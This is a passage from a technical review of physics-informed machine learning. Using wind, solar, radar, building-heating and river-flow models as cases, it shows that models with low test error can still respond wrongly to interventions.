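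An engineer who accepts the threshold could switch to a small network or to piecewise linear regression, though either would have a somewhat higher error. Letzgus and Müller also tried three ways of improving the large network.

Stronger regularisation, a heavier penalty on large network weights, improved the density score considerably but worsened the turbulence score and slightly lowered the wind speed score. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on how much each input counts towards R²_phys.

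Another remedy is to remove every training record on which the baseline's error exceeds a threshold. Letzgus and Müller tried thresholds of 100, 50, 25 and 10 kW. This filtering can remove records from faulty sensors, but it can also remove real behaviour that the baseline does not describe. As the threshold fell, the network became more like the baseline in both strategy and accuracy. This is a particular drawback on turbine A, where the baseline is least accurate.

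The last remedy is to train the network on the baseline's residual, the difference between the measured output and the baseline's prediction. If the baseline predicts 900 kW and the turbine produces 940 kW, the network learns to predict +40 kW. The final forecast is the baseline's prediction plus the network's correction. An engineer can then compute attributions for the correction alone and see what the network has added to the physics.

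All three remedies raised R²_phys, to as much as 0.965. Some of the improved networks had an RMSE of around 35 kW, less than 2% above the original.

For the filter and the residual method, part of the rise in score comes from the method itself. Shapley values are additive, so the attributions of a combined model equal the baseline's attributions plus those of the correction. A network that always predicted a correction of zero would therefore score perfectly without having learned anything. Regularisation does not use the baseline, so the better density score it produced is stronger evidence that the network learned better physics.

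Letzgus and Müller tested the improved networks only on the ordinary test year, not in the short-training experiment. The extra error of up to 2% was therefore measured, but the gain in robustness is inferred from other models. Letzgus and Müller leave it to an expert to choose the appropriate level of R²_phys by judging how representative the available data are.

### Later studies of wind and solar power

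Later studies have tested parts of this argument, but the ones below do not re-examine the correlation between a compliance score and error in new conditions.

Qiao, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Earth World Model*, also found that accuracy does not guarantee a physically correct response. They predicted power from weather forecasts at one wind site and six solar sites, then ran an intervention test. For wind, they multiplied the forecast wind speed by factors between 0.4 and 1.5 and measured the proportional change in the model's internal "effective wind speed", from which it calculates power. For solar, they raised the sunlight by 20% and measured the change in predicted power. A response of 1 is fully proportional. In the table, R² measures the fit to the measured power, where 1 is perfect, and is unrelated to R²_phys.

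| Model in Qiao and colleagues | R² | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, comparison model | 0.816 | 0.24 |
| Wind, main model with a physical power formula | 0.735 | 1.00 |
| Wind, main model with a different power stage | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Solar, learned power stage | 0.859 | 0.18 |
| Solar, physical power formula | 0.825 | 0.92 |

The solar model with the learned power stage has the better fit, but it predicts only about 4% more power from 20% more sunlight. Another wind model had an R² of 0.808, but when Qiao and colleagues changed the wind late in the forecast period, its predicted power for earlier times changed too, even though later wind cannot affect earlier power.

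A weak response can be appropriate in a forecasting model, because weather forecasts contain errors and a model that minimises squared error should respond less strongly to an unreliable input. Qiao and colleagues note that a flexible output stage can compensate for such errors while weakening the response. But the same model would underestimate the extra power from a real 20% increase in sunlight. The wind measure is also taken before the conversion to power, so it cannot confirm that the predicted power responds correctly. The experiments by Qiao and colleagues do not show whether models that comply better with physics make smaller errors in unfamiliar weather.

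*Enhancing Power Prediction of Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) varied one input of each solar model while keeping the others fixed. The trained models followed the expected trend for sunlight but not for module temperature or hour of the day, much as the wind models learned the effect of wind speed better than the effects of density and turbulence. PVPro, a method based on a physical model of the panels, followed the expected trends and also predicted more accurately than the trained models. The result for hour of the day deserves less weight, because changing the hour while keeping the sunlight fixed can pair midday sunlight with an evening hour.

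A score like R²_phys would be harder to use for solar forecasts, whose inputs often duplicate one another. When Khan and colleagues removed four inputs related to sunlight, their model's error rose only from 11.79% to 11.85% of capacity, but the sun's elevation, which had ranked low, became the second most important input. A score based on attributions could therefore rate two almost equally accurate forecasts very differently.

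The most direct challenge to training on the residual comes from *The Utility of Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Solar Power Production Forecasting* (Pavlík, Rohrhofer and Geiger, 2026), which used more than three million daily records from 3,713 solar installations in 33 European countries. It compared an ordinary network with one that learned the residual of a physical model of panel efficiency. The residual network had a slightly lower error throughout training on the validation set, a random 1% of the earlier records, but showed no consistent gain on the test set, which held the latest 20% of the records. Here too, an advantage on a random validation set did not hold consistently on later data.

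The residual network did no better than the ordinary network under conditions where physics should help most. When Pavlík and colleagues trained on one country and tested on another, the residual network was better in some cases and worse in others, though they ran each comparison only once. When they cut the training data to a ten-thousandth, roughly 250 daily records, the physical model on its own became competitive with the networks, but the ordinary network still had a lower error than the residual network on most measures.

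These results weaken the case that the residual method makes models more robust. They provide less evidence about R²_phys, because Pavlík and colleagues did not measure the networks' strategies. They suggest that the ordinary network may have learned the relevant physics from the data, leaving the physical model little to correct. For wind, *UniWind* (2026) supports the combined approach more strongly. It adds a learned correction to a physical estimate, and this appeared to make the model less sensitive to forecast errors in a test with deliberately disturbed weather forecasts.

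How much a physical baseline helps in new conditions also depends on whether its assumptions hold there. *R²Energy* (2026) compares forecasting models in extreme weather, using a fixed power curve as the baseline for wind. In rainstorms, only 27% to 49% of the baseline's forecasts met the industry's accuracy margins. The study attributes this to turbulence that a fixed curve cannot represent. A model that stayed close to this baseline would probably fail in the same storms, even with a high compliance score.

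## Radar signals of a walking person: similar error, different physics

Doppler radar allows a more direct test of a model's physics than a wind turbine does. It measures how fast things move towards or away from it, and a simple law links that speed to the echo's frequency. Researchers can therefore change the speed in a recorded movement and calculate how the echo should change, without a manufacturer's curve or a turbulence correction. In *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) did this with neural networks that predict radar signals. Some of their models had almost the same test error but followed the law to very different degrees.

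### From body markers to a radar spectrum

Radar can recognise what a person is doing without a camera, but recording enough radar data to train a system to do this is expensive. Recordings of body movement are more plentiful, so Chen, Parker and Arora (2025), in *MoCap2Radar*, trained a network to convert them into radar signals. A man wearing 53 reflective markers walked around a motion-capture laboratory. Twelve cameras recorded the markers' positions 250 times a second while a small 5.8 GHz radar recorded the echoes from his body.

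For each second of movement, the network receives the marker positions and predicts a spectrum, the strength of the echo at 256 frequencies 1 Hz apart. Successive spectra form a spectrogram, which shows how the frequencies change over time. The researchers chose to predict spectra because predicting the raw radar signal would require knowing the position of the whole body surface to within about 1 mm.

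A moving reflector shifts the frequency of the echo by

f = 2v/λ,

where v is the radial velocity, the speed along the line to the radar, and λ is the wavelength, here 5.18 cm. The factor of 2 arises because movement changes the length of the path both out and back. A person walking straight towards the radar at 1 m/s shifts the echo by about 39 Hz. Walking away gives the same shift with the opposite sign, and walking across the line of sight gives almost none. Arms and legs swing at their own speeds, so a walker's echo covers a range of frequencies.

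The training data contain positions and spectra but no velocities. A network can follow the law only if it compares positions at different moments.

In the 2026 study, the training data came from walks along the room's diagonals at several speeds. The test was five minutes of free walking with frequent changes of speed and direction, so it already included a distribution shift. The test error is the mean absolute difference between predicted and measured spectra in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit in which 10 dB is a tenfold difference in power.

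### Two tests built on the Doppler law

The alignment score uses the centre frequency of each predicted spectrum, the average of the 256 frequencies weighted by power:

f_c = Σ P_k f_k / Σ P_k,

where P_k is the predicted power at frequency f_k. To get the physical value, Chen and colleagues calculated each marker's radial velocity, converted it to a frequency with the Doppler formula and averaged the 53 results, giving larger parts of the body more weight. The score is the correlation between the predicted and physical centre frequencies over the test recording.

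The scaling score comes from an intervention test that multiplies all radial velocities by a factor α, using ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. The centre frequencies should then scale by the same factor. *LAWFUL*, a follow-up by the same team (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026), describes how to construct such inputs. It splits each marker's movement between frames into a part along the line to the radar and a part across it, multiplies only the first part by α, and adds up the steps from the starting position. With α = 0.5, a man who approached the radar by a metre would approach by half a metre instead, and his sideways movement would stay the same.

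For each α, a straight-line fit of the new centre frequencies against the original ones gives the factor α_pred by which the model's output really changed. The score is

1 − Σ(α − α_pred)² / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average of the ten factors, 0.55. A perfect response scores 1. A model that ignored speed would have α_pred = 1 every time. The upper sum would then be 2.85 and the lower one 0.825, for a score of −2.45.

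In a variant with α = −1, approaching motion becomes receding motion, so the predicted centre frequency should change sign. The sign score is the share of time windows in which it does.

### Removing attention over time

Five of the six models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different items according to their relevance. Here, attention works first across the markers within a frame, then across the frames within a second. The "flat" model treats all markers alike, while the "hierarchical" one first groups them by body segment. To see what each kind of attention contributes, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a plain average. The sixth model is a simple network with one hidden layer. The table gives averages over six training runs that differ only in their random choices (seeds).

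| Model | Test error (dB) | Alignment | Scaling | Alignment, motion reversed | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Hierarchical | 4.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| No attention across markers | 4.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| No attention over time | 4.95 | 0.30 | −1.12 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
| No attention at all | 5.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
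| Simple network | 8.03 | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.01 | 0.31 |

Removing attention over time from the hierarchical model raises the test error by less than 3%, from 4.82 to 4.95 dB, but alignment falls from 0.93 to 0.30 and the scaling score from 0.92 to −1.12. If the response is roughly a straight line, a score of −1.12 means the predicted frequency changes about a fifth as much as it should. Halving the walker's speed would then lower the predicted frequency by about 11% instead of 50%.

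Test error put the models in nearly the right order. The three models with attention over time have the lowest errors, and the one with the lowest error has excellent physics scores, so an engineer who chose by average test error would have chosen a good model.

The difference in error does not show how much the models differ in the physics they learned. At only 0.12 dB, it could seem acceptable in exchange for a simpler model. Chance could also reverse a difference this small. Across training runs, the errors had standard deviations of 0.075 dB for the hierarchical model and 0.042 dB for the version without attention over time. If that variation is normally distributed, comparing one run of each would favour the wrong model about one time in thirteen.

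The follow-up study shows why attention over time matters so much. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates each marker's radial velocity from the internal numbers of a flat model. The formula accounted for 2% of the variation in velocity when applied just before the attention over time, and 76% when applied to the combined output of the most important attention units. One of these units concentrates on the earliest frames of the one-second window and another on the latest, and calculating a change in distance requires both.

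### Why the average error hides the failure

All 256 frequencies count equally towards the test error, and most contain little or no echo from the body. The centre frequency depends mainly on the strongest frequencies, because a frequency that is 20 dB stronger has a hundred times the weight.

Suppose the whole echo sits at +40 Hz, 30 dB above a flat background. A model with no information about the direction of movement might predict 15 dB at both +40 and −40 Hz. Being wrong by 15 dB at these two frequencies and exactly right at the other 254 adds 30/256 = 0.12 dB to the average error, but the centre frequency drops from about 32 Hz to almost zero. Guessing the direction at random would add the same 0.12 dB on average, so the error measure does not favour choosing one direction over predicting both. A real echo is more spread out, but the model without attention over time did produce a noticeably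 flattened centre-frequency curve.

Random fluctuation also makes the difference look smaller. *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022) gives a standard model of these fluctuations, in which their spread on a logarithmic scale does not depend on signal strength. For a single spectrum without averaging, its formula gives a standard deviation of 5.6 dB, so even the best possible prediction would miss by about 4.2 dB on average. If the walking data behave this way, most of each transformer's error is unpredictable noise, and removing attention over time raises the avoidable part from about 0.6 to 0.75 dB.

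Comparing spectra frequency by frequency also ignores how far apart their peaks are. Once the predicted and true peaks no longer overlap, an echo 80 Hz out of place adds no more error than one 20 Hz out of place. Turian and Henry (2020) demonstrated the problem in *I'm Sorry for Your Loss* by moving one pure tone further from another and checking whether the measured distance grew. The distance between logarithmic spectrograms grew in 54% of trials for a small step in pitch and 68% for a step of half an octave, where guessing would give 50%. The distance between centre frequencies grew every time, but the centre frequency would be hard to use as a training target because its gradient, which a training algorithm follows, pointed the right way in only about half the trials.

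This insensitivity matters when synthetic radar data is used to train other systems. *HybridSim* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared radar simulators by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of average squared error in which higher is better. Two existing simulators scored 20.02 and 20.09 dB, but classifiers trained on their output recognised 31% and 54% of real activities. A variant of the team's own simulator scored lower, at 19.12 dB, but led to 86% accuracy. Xiong and colleagues explain that background noise fills most of the radar image, so the body's motion has little effect on the average. Recognition accuracy doesn't measure physics alone, though, since adding realistic noise to the full version of their simulator raised it from 73% to 92%.

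In an earlier study, *Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Erol, Gurbuz and Amin (2020) tested the movement itself. They found that 15% of the walking signatures from a generative network broke all three of their basic rules, including that the legs must reach higher frequencies than the torso. Filtering out implausible signatures improved a classifier's accuracy by 9%.

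### A poor model with a good scaling score

The simple network has by far the largest test error, and its alignment of 0.01 means its centre frequency is unrelated to the walker's motion. Yet it scores 0.65 on scaling, far above the transformers without attention over time.

This is possible because the scaling test compares a model only with its own original prediction. A wrong centre frequency gets a good score if it shrinks in proportion when the walker slows down. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a simple network is nearly linear, so scaling the motion tends to scale the output. They consider the network's sign score consistent with this, but near-linearity can't fully explain the result. A centre frequency proportional to velocity would also change sign when the velocity does, and this network's does so in only 31% of windows. Whatever the explanation, the scaling score means little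 for a model with poor alignment.

### Reversed motion

When the motion is reversed, the transformers without attention over time score about 0.05. Chen and colleagues describe this as collapsing to chance level, although they define chance as 0.5. The score means that the predicted centre frequency kept its original sign, which is wrong after the reversal, in roughly 95% of windows. We would expect this from a model whose predictions barely depend on the direction of movement, but not from random guessing.

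The alignment scores support the same conclusion. If the predictions stayed the same while the correct values changed sign, an alignment of 0.30 would become −0.30. The measured value is −0.27. For the model without attention, the measured alignment changes from 0.28 to −0.28.

It is unknown what these models rely on instead, but one possibility is posture. The study describes no backward walking, so a man facing the radar was normally approaching it. Reversing his radial velocity makes him drift backwards while still facing the radar. A model that had learned to use posture would still predict an approach. Recordings of someone walking backwards could test this.

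The models with attention over time also handle reversal poorly, changing the sign in only about 70% of windows. The follow-up study reports a much better result for the flat design, a scaling score of 0.988 over factors from −1.16 to 1.16. The two scores count errors differently. The sign score weights all windows equally, including those in which the man turns or walks sideways and a tiny error can flip the sign. The fit behind the scaling score gives most weight to windows with large shifts. With the wider range of factors, the same errors also lower the scaling score less, because the formula divides the squared errors by a spread about five times as large.

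Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 1.16 because the radar cannot resolve speeds above 2.6 m/s. Above that limit, the model's predictions no longer matched the law closely. In a separate test, they removed all radial movement and scaled only the sideways movement. This should have almost no effect on the frequency, and the model's response was small.

### Limits of the tests

Multiplying a model's predictions by a constant changes neither the alignment score nor the scaling score, as with R²_phys. A model that had learned f = v/λ, half the correct value, could therefore get full marks on both, and on the sign score. Chen and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient. A low score reliably indicates a failure, but a high score confirms agreement only with the physics tested. A model could also get the centre frequency right but misplace the weaker echoes of the arms and legs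 around it.

The alignment score uses a rough reference that weights each body part by its share of the skin surface, taken from a 1951 article on treating burns. The strength of a radar echo also depends on the angle of the reflecting surface, so a model that learned this effect correctly would depart from the fixed weights. In the 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues suspected that their network had learned how the orientation of the forearm affects its echo. The 2026 study gives no alignment score for the measured spectra, so it is unclear how close to 1 a perfect model would come. This uncertainty hardly affects the fall from 0.93 to 0.30, but it makes the small differences among the best models hard to interpret.

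All the data come from one man in one laboratory, and the main comparison uses a single free walk. The six seeds show how much the results vary between training runs, but not between people. Body shape and gait affect the echo, and none of this team's three studies tested the models on a second person.

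## Room temperature models that get the effect of heating wrong

A room temperature model often has to guide a decision, whereas the radar models described movements that had already happened. A heating controller uses the model to compare actions before taking any of them. In model predictive control, the controller runs many heating plans through the model, picks the cheapest one that keeps the room comfortable, carries out its first step and then plans again. In reinforcement learning, a control program trains on a simulated building before it runs a real one. Both methods need a model that predicts room temperature from the heating power, the weather and the temperature of neighbouring rooms.

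If the model predicts that heating cools the room, a controller that uses it will switch the heating off when people are cold. If the model predicts that heating does nothing, the cheapest plan is always to leave the heating off. A model can make either mistake and still forecast accurately as long as the old controller runs the heating.

### What heat must do to a prediction

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, set out a minimum physical requirement. With everything else unchanged, more heating, warmer outside air or a warmer neighbouring room must raise the predicted temperature. Let T be the room's temperature, u its heating power (negative for cooling), T_out the outside temperature and T_next the temperature next door. For a prediction at step i and a change at any earlier step j,

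∂Tᵢ/∂uⱼ > 0,  ∂Tᵢ/∂T_out,ⱼ > 0,  ∂Tᵢ/∂T_next,ⱼ > 0.

Each derivative is the change in the later temperature per small change in the earlier input. For rooms further away, the last condition applies only after enough steps for heat to reach them, since heat moves one room per step.

These conditions are much harder to dispute than the turbulence correction behind R²_phys. They are also easy to satisfy, since a model passes even if full heating warms the room by only a thousandth of a degree.

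### Ten models of one flat

The data came from a flat in Dübendorf, Switzerland, with a living room between two bedrooms. Water flowing through ceiling panels heats or cools the rooms. The records cover three years in 15-minute steps. The flat has a single power meter, so the researchers estimated each room's share of the power from how long its valves were open. Each model had to predict the temperatures of all three rooms over three days, given the actual weather and heating power. The researchers tested this on more than 750 held-out stretches of data.

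The recurrent network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps an internal memory. The physics-informed network was the same LSTM, trained with a penalty for breaking the sign conditions on heating and outside air. The linear model added up the effects of heating, sunshine and heat flow through the walls. The three versions of the physically consistent network combined a similar linear part with an LSTM for sunshine and time of day, and differed in how much they shared between rooms. The autoregressive models predicted each temperature as a weighted sum of recent temperatures and other inputs.

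| Model | Average error (°C) | Signs guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.79 | Yes |
| Linear, plus a network that receives every input | 1.79 | No |
| Linear, plus a network that receives only sunshine and time | 1.50 | Yes |
| Autoregressive, two versions | 1.68 and 1.35 | No |
| Physics-informed LSTM | 1.37 | No |
| LSTM | 1.27 | No |
| Physically consistent, three versions | 1.17 to 1.25 | Yes |

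The figures probably make the networks look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same held-out data to select each network's weights and reported the best training run.

Choosing the model with the lowest error would have worked here, because the physically consistent networks have the lowest errors. But an engineer choosing between only the LSTM and the linear model in this way would have picked the LSTM, whose error is 29% lower.

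### Replaying the same days with different heating

Di Natale and colleagues then ran an intervention test in which they replaced the heating power that one bedroom had received over three days in March 2021, first with equally strong cooling and then with no power. The other two rooms had no heating or cooling in any of the runs.

In the physically consistent network, heating warmed the bedroom, then the living room and later the far bedroom, and cooling did the opposite. The LSTM and the physics-informed network each predicted almost the same temperatures in all three runs. Where the runs differed, cooling sometimes gave a higher temperature than heating, mainly in the living room near the start of the three days.

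The linear model barely responded either, but it kept the temperatures in the right order. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had allowed only positive coefficients after an ordinary least-squares fit produced physically impossible ones. The more accurate of the autoregressive models had no such restriction and learned a negative coefficient for heating in the living room, so wrong signs are not limited to neural networks.

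Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar failure in an LSTM model of a student office in Syracuse, New York. The LSTM predicted the temperature over the next 24 hours with an average error of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.41 °C for a network built so that heating raises the predicted temperature. But in their example, the LSTM predicted the same temperatures with 4 kW of cooling as with 4 kW of heating.

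### How a thermostat hides the effect of heating

A thermostat turns up the heating when a room is cold, so strong heating and low temperatures occur together in the records. Suppose a room would have temperature w without heating and each kilowatt of heating adds 2 °C, so with u kilowatts its temperature is T = w + 2u. The thermostat supplies more power on colder days, but not enough to fully offset the cold.

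| Day | Temperature without heating (w) | Heating (u) | Recorded temperature (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 °C | 0 kW | 20 °C |
| Cool | 16 °C | 1.5 kW | 19 °C |
| Cold | 12 °C | 3 kW | 18 °C |

A straight line fitted to heating and temperature gives T = 20 − ⅔u, so each kilowatt appears to cool the room by 0.67 °C. The line fits all three days exactly, and it will pass any test on new days with the same thermostat. For example, when w is 14 °C, the thermostat supplies 2.25 kW and the room reaches 18.5 °C, as the line predicts. But a controller that used this line to reach 20 °C on the cold day would turn the heating off, and the room would fall to 12 °C.

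Adding the weather to the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because the rule T = 15 + w/4, which leaves out the heating, also fits every day exactly.

| Rule | Error on recorded days | Cold day, heating off | Cold day, 4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| w + 2u (correct) | 0 | 12 °C | 20 °C |
| 15 + w/4 | 0 | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| 20 − ⅔u | 0 | 20 °C | 17.3 °C |

This is underspecification, as with the two wind sensors, and more days of data under the same thermostat would not resolve it. One cold day with the heating deliberately held at 1 kW would expose both wrong rules, because the room would reach 14 °C while they predict 18 °C and 19.3 °C.

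Di Natale and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the Swiss flat. Its east side is entirely glass, so the sun strongly affects the temperature, and every controller used during the three years reacted to the weather in much the same way. A network could therefore learn the controller's usual reaction as part of the weather's effect and predict the temperature from the weather alone. In the Syracuse office, the LSTM's violations of the expected response grew as Jiang and colleagues lengthened the training period from 7 to 300 days.

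Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, tested a simple physical model fitted to ordinary operating data from simulated buildings. In Phoenix, it predicted the direction of cooling's effect correctly only 1% of the time. It also had the largest forecast error of the models compared there, so its test error would have signalled a problem, although Wang presents this as a case of good forecasts hiding a wrong response. The Chicago result is better evidence for that argument. The model had the lowest forecast error there and got the direction right 93% of the time, but its error for the effect of a change in heating was 1.36 °C, against 0.75 °C for Wang's own model.

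Wang reduces the confusion by fitting the model in two stages. The first uses only periods when the equipment is off, to learn how the room's temperature changes without it. The second uses periods when the equipment is on, and attributes to it any temperature change the first stage doesn't explain.

### Building the right sign into the model

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, introduced the consistent design for a single bedroom of the same flat. In slightly simplified form, it calculates the next temperature as

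Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + f(xₖ) + a·uₖ − b(Tₖ − T_out,ₖ) − c(Tₖ − T_next,ₖ).

Here f is a neural network and x contains the sunshine and the time. The coefficient a is the warming per unit of power, and b and c set how fast heat flows to the outside and to the next room. Training adjusts the network and the coefficients together.

One extra kilowatt in a single step raises the next temperature by a. At every later step, the room keeps a fraction 1 − b − c of the extra warmth, so after j steps the rise is

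a(1 − b − c)^(j−1).

This is positive whenever a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. For example, with a = 0.1 °C per kilowatt and b + c = 0.01, the room is 0.1 °C warmer after 15 minutes and still 0.04 °C warmer a day later. The same argument applies to outside air, with b replacing the first a, and to the neighbouring room, with c replacing it. The 2022 study extends the proof to several connected rooms. It keeps each coefficient positive by writing it as a starting value multiplied by an exponential, which is always positive.

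The guarantee holds only if f does not receive the heating power, the outside temperature or the room temperatures. If f received the heating power, it could learn a response of −0.2u, which would outweigh a correct response of +0.1u. In the replay test, the linear model with an added network that received every input often predicted higher temperatures with cooling, although it responded more strongly to heating than the LSTM did. Withholding those inputs from the added network guaranteed that the model's responses had the correct signs and cut the error from 1.79 to 1.50 °C.

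The physically consistent networks had errors 2% to 8% lower than the LSTM's. In the single-bedroom study, the LSTM's squared error was less than half the consistent network's on the training data but 18% higher on held-out data, so the built-in physics seems to have helped by reducing overfitting. But in the Syracuse office, the physical constraint slightly increased the error. *Physics vs. Structure* (2026), a benchmark of five kinds of building model, notes that there is little quantitative evidence on when added physics helps.

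The design guarantees the sign of the response to heating but not its size. In the single-bedroom study, the researchers started training with a value of a at which full heating warms the room by 2 °C in four hours. After training, the warming was 2.01 °C. The initial value may have been accurate, or the data may have contained too little information to correct it. The second explanation is plausible because the linear model found almost no effect of heating in the same flat. The guarantee also does not cover sunshine, so f could still learn that more sun cools the room.

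### Why a penalty was not enough

The physics-informed LSTM minimised

prediction error + 100 × penalty,

where the penalty adds up the sizes of all derivatives with the wrong sign. Di Natale and colleagues checked more than two million derivatives for this network and as many for the ordinary LSTM. The penalty had made the derivatives smaller, but the same proportion still had the wrong sign.

The form of the penalty helps explain this. Shrinking every response to a tenth of its size cuts the penalty by 90% but doesn't correct any wrong signs. It also barely reduces accuracy when a network can fit the records without responding to heating at all.

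The researchers did not tune the penalty's weight of 100, and another value might have worked better. Even with a better value, training would only have discouraged wrong signs in the training examples, and the network could still have produced them elsewhere. To save computing time, the penalty also covered only the temperature at the end of the three days, whereas the visible mistakes occurred mostly near the start. A built-in constraint applies to every input and throughout the three days, because no setting of the network's weights can break it.

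Jiang and colleagues compared a constraint with an extra training term for the Syracuse office. Networks with the constraint had no violations, whatever the length of the training data, while the extra term made the response worse in most cases. But the term rewarded matching the rises and falls in the measured temperature and did not directly penalise wrong signs, so this result is weaker evidence against penalties than the Swiss result.

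### From the right sign to good control

Controllers often compare plans that move heating from one time to another, and a model can misjudge these plans even if it gets the sign of each heating effect right. If a plan adds 2 kW in the morning and removes 1 kW in the afternoon, whether the evening is warmer depends on how quickly the room loses heat. This may be why Wang's model, which guarantees the sign of each separate heating effect, predicted the direction of the overall effect correctly only 85% of the time in Chicago.

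Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, measured the size of the response as well. They tested large pretrained networks that forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. In simulated houses with heat pumps, they replayed the same day under seven heating plans. For each plan, they calculated how far the temperature departed from the average over all the plans, both in the simulation (Δy) and in the forecast (Δŷ). The response gain is

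Σ Δŷ·Δy / Σ (Δy)².

A gain of 1 means the predicted response is the right size. If two plans really lead to temperatures 1 °C above and below their average, but the forecasts are only 0.2 °C above and below, the gain is 0.2.

Lengthening a history of ordinary thermostat control from 1 day to 21 days reduced the forecast error but did not improve the gain. The gain approached 1 only when the history was long and contained large random changes in the temperature of the heating water, which could make a house uncomfortable. A linear model fitted to the same history usually had a higher gain.

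Amria and colleagues say, however, that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between response gain and control performance. In 17 simulated houses, they scored controllers on energy use and discomfort combined. With two days of ordinary history, a controller using the pretrained network Chronos-2 scored 39% better than one using the linear model, but with five days it scored 78% worse. One possible reason for the lack of a clear relationship is that the controller's own actions soon enter the history and provide the missing variation.

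Predictive control and reinforcement learning are not widely used in buildings, according to Khabbazi and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 24 papers on field trials in homes and 80 on trials in commercial buildings. Jiang and colleagues ran a three-month field trial in the Syracuse office, using a controller trained on their constrained network. Compared with a standard control sequence, it cut the heating and cooling load by about 31% and reduced average daily discomfort from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours outside the comfort range. They did not test a controller trained on the LSTM, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from having the right sign.

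The constrained network also predicted temperatures that were too high after the students moved out, because the heat lamps that replaced them gave off less heat than the network had learned to account for. No sign condition could have prevented this error. The controller kept cooling a room that did not need it, and the researchers had to retrain both the network and the controller.

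## River flow models and their response to warmer air

Water planners need to know how a river will respond to warmer air, but they can't test this by warming the air over its catchment, the land that drains into it. They rely instead on rainfall-runoff models, which predict a river's flow from the weather over the catchment.

Process-based models, the older kind, use equations to track water as it moves between a few stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Hydrologists calibrate these models by adjusting their parameters until the simulated flow matches past records. The newer kind is usually an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that failed the heating test in the Swiss flat. Hydrologists often train one LSTM on many catchments at once, giving it each catchment's daily weather and fixed attributes, such as slope and soil. In most comparisons, these networks predict past flows more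 accurately than process-based models, even in catchments left out of training. The gap may be closing, since *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports a process-based model that matches deep-learning accuracy on three continents.

### Accuracy and the water balance

The usual accuracy score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_sim − Q_obs)² / Σ(Q_obs − Q_mean)²,

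where Q_sim is the simulated flow, Q_obs the measured flow and Q_mean the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The upper sum contains the same squared errors as the RMSE. Dividing by the river's own variation lets hydrologists compare large rivers with small ones.

A model can have a high NSE without conserving water. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same daily flow record. One conserved water and had an NSE of 0.97. The other failed to account for 15% of the incoming water but still had an NSE of 0.93, far above the 0.75 that a common guideline rates as very good.

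Over many years, the stores change little compared with the total rain and snow, so

runoff ≈ precipitation − evaporation,

where evaporation includes the water that plants release. The runoff ratio is the share of precipitation that reaches the river. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year and 600 mm evaporates. The remaining 400 mm reaches the river, a runoff ratio of 0.4. If warmer air raises evaporation by 10% and precipitation stays the same, only 340 mm is left and the flow falls by 15%. The main exception is a catchment with glaciers, where warming adds meltwater until the ice runs out.

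### Fifteen watersheds in California

In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) build on their test of this expectation in California two years earlier. They trained an LSTM on 15 catchments that drain into the Central Valley, using flows from 1989 to 2003, and tested it on the following ten years. Three process-based models received the same precipitation and temperature records. The LSTM had an average NSE of 0.86. The best process-based model, SAC-SMA, which US forecasters use, had 0.79, and the weakest had 0.64.

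The researchers then raised every temperature in the test period by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. In all four models, flow shifted from summer to winter, as it should when more precipitation falls as rain and snow melts earlier. But yearly flow on the Feather River fell by 16 to 26 mm per degree of warming in the process-based models and rose slightly in the LSTM. With warming, the process-based models' runoff ratios fell in all 15 watersheds, while the LSTM's rose in six.

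A harder accuracy test did not reveal the fault. When Wi and Steinschneider retrained the LSTM on the 15 coldest years and tested it on the 10 warmest, its average NSE was still 0.79. Warm years in the record are probably much less than 4 °C warmer than cold ones, and storms and snowmelt account for most of the daily variation that the NSE measures.

Adding physics through the training data had mixed results. In one version, the LSTM had to predict a process-based model's evaporation as well as the flow. It learned to match that evaporation almost perfectly, and its predictions of evaporation rose with warming, but the number of watersheds with a rising runoff ratio barely changed. Nothing in the network required evaporation and flow to draw on the same supply of water. In another version, the researchers supplied the evaporation as an input. The runoff ratio no longer rose in any watershed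 when the evaporation came from SAC-SMA, but it rose in more watersheds than before when the evaporation came from either of the other two models. All these versions predicted past flows about as well as the original LSTM, so their NSE could not be used to tell which responded correctly to warming.

More varied training data helped more. Wi and Steinschneider ran the same test on an existing LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States. Its runoff ratio rose in only 27 of them, about 5%, compared with 40% for the Californian network. This comparison makes the national network look better than it is, because many of its catchments are in the eastern states, where the problem never appeared. Some of the 27 increases may be correct, because 17 of those catchments contain some permanent snow or ice, though only nine have more than 1% of their area covered. But the ratio also rose in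 parts of southern California and Arizona with little or no snow, where the researchers could think of no physical cause.

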